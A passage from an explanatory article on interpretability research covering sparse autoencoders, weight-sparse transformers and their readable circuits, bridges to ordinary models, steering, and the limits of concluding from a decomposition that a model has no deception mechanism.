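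However, the penalty adds pressure towards sparsity, so researchers may have to weaken the minimality loss to compensate. The penalty also favours splitting a single mechanism that acts on half of all tokens, and the removal test has to prevent this, as it does with the lookup table. The penalty doesn't help in the hardest case, where A and B both act on every input, because it is equal for the true pair and the mixtures.

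Another option is to stop applying the preference for sparsity to mechanisms that are always on. Delisle and Tan did this for one direction, which they removed before training an autoencoder and added back afterwards. Researchers can also build a model with separate sparse and dense parts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a model by Drori that combines a sparse core with a dense output layer, and they report that this loses less performance than making everything sparse.

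Separating the always-on part keeps it from distorting the rest of the description but doesn't explain it. If that part consists of a few dozen signals, people could study them one by one with other methods. If it contains hundreds of mechanisms that run together, as in Gibson's picture, most of the difficulty would remain in that part.

### Training the network to be sparse

Researchers can force a network to be sparse during training instead of assuming that an existing one already is. Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits that performed equally well in an ordinary model with a similar training loss.

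Some of the circuits are small enough to read completely. One, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records its type, and an attention head then copies the type to the end of the string.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. This explanation predicts that a long list will dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make those mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because a made-up explanation would be unlikely to predict a new failure.

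Drori mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, but used the pruning method that also solved the nonsense task. The ratio of 16 may therefore change under a stricter test. Drori's criticism is of how researchers extract circuits, and it doesn't show that sparse training itself fails.

Even in sparse models, most nonzero weights are hard to explain one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered, then tested whether the rule worked reliably on new text. In two sparse models, the rules passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

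The main drawback of sparse models is their inefficiency. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same ability, and don't expect them ever to reach the frontier. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also still difficult.

They therefore tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A second test had a weaker effect. The results show that the two models share some information, but not that the ordinary model computes it in the same few steps. *Sparse Weight Decomposition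 for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to get circuits from ordinary models without the computation needed to train a sparse one.

Closing quotation marks is also a much simpler task than the behaviour that worries people. A commenter on the forum post by Gao and colleagues noted that the circuits for a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and a few attention channels. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. As a smaller goal, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on an important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. That would take less compute, but it would explain only the behaviour that those tasks bring out.

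### Uses that don't depend on the assumption

Some uses of these methods, such as steering, need only a part that does something useful. Someone who strengthens a latent to change a model's tone can measure whether the tone changes and what else changes with it, even if many other latents also contribute. Editing a VPD piece, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for emoticons, is similar.

Distorted latents still make steering less effective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that strengthening a mixed latent pushes the model towards several features at once, perhaps in a combination that never occurs in its training. If the features rarely occur together, strengthening the latent adds a negative amount of one of them, which may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that this helps explain why steering with autoencoders often gives disappointing results. But people can find these failures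 by testing the steered model, so the method doesn't have to be right about how many mechanisms act.

Using autoencoders to find leads is also fairly safe. *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover things that researchers didn't know to look for. If a latent fires on suspicious conversations, researchers can test what it represents with new prompts, ablations or edits. If it turns out to be an artefact, they have lost some time. Inferring that a model lacks a feature because the autoencoder has no latent for it is much weaker. An autoencoder may have no latent for deception because the model has no such feature, because the feature was mixed into others, or because it fell outside the limit on active latents.

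Complete accounts depend much more heavily on the assumption. To conclude from a decomposition that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers would have to know that the parts are real mechanisms, that explanations of separate inputs fit together, and that nothing important remains in the error. The first condition can fail if a part mixes several mechanisms, the second if the decomposition works like a lookup table, and the third if many small contributors are left out. A low L0 isn't evidence that any of these conditions holds, because a description that uses very few parts can still fail in each of these ways.
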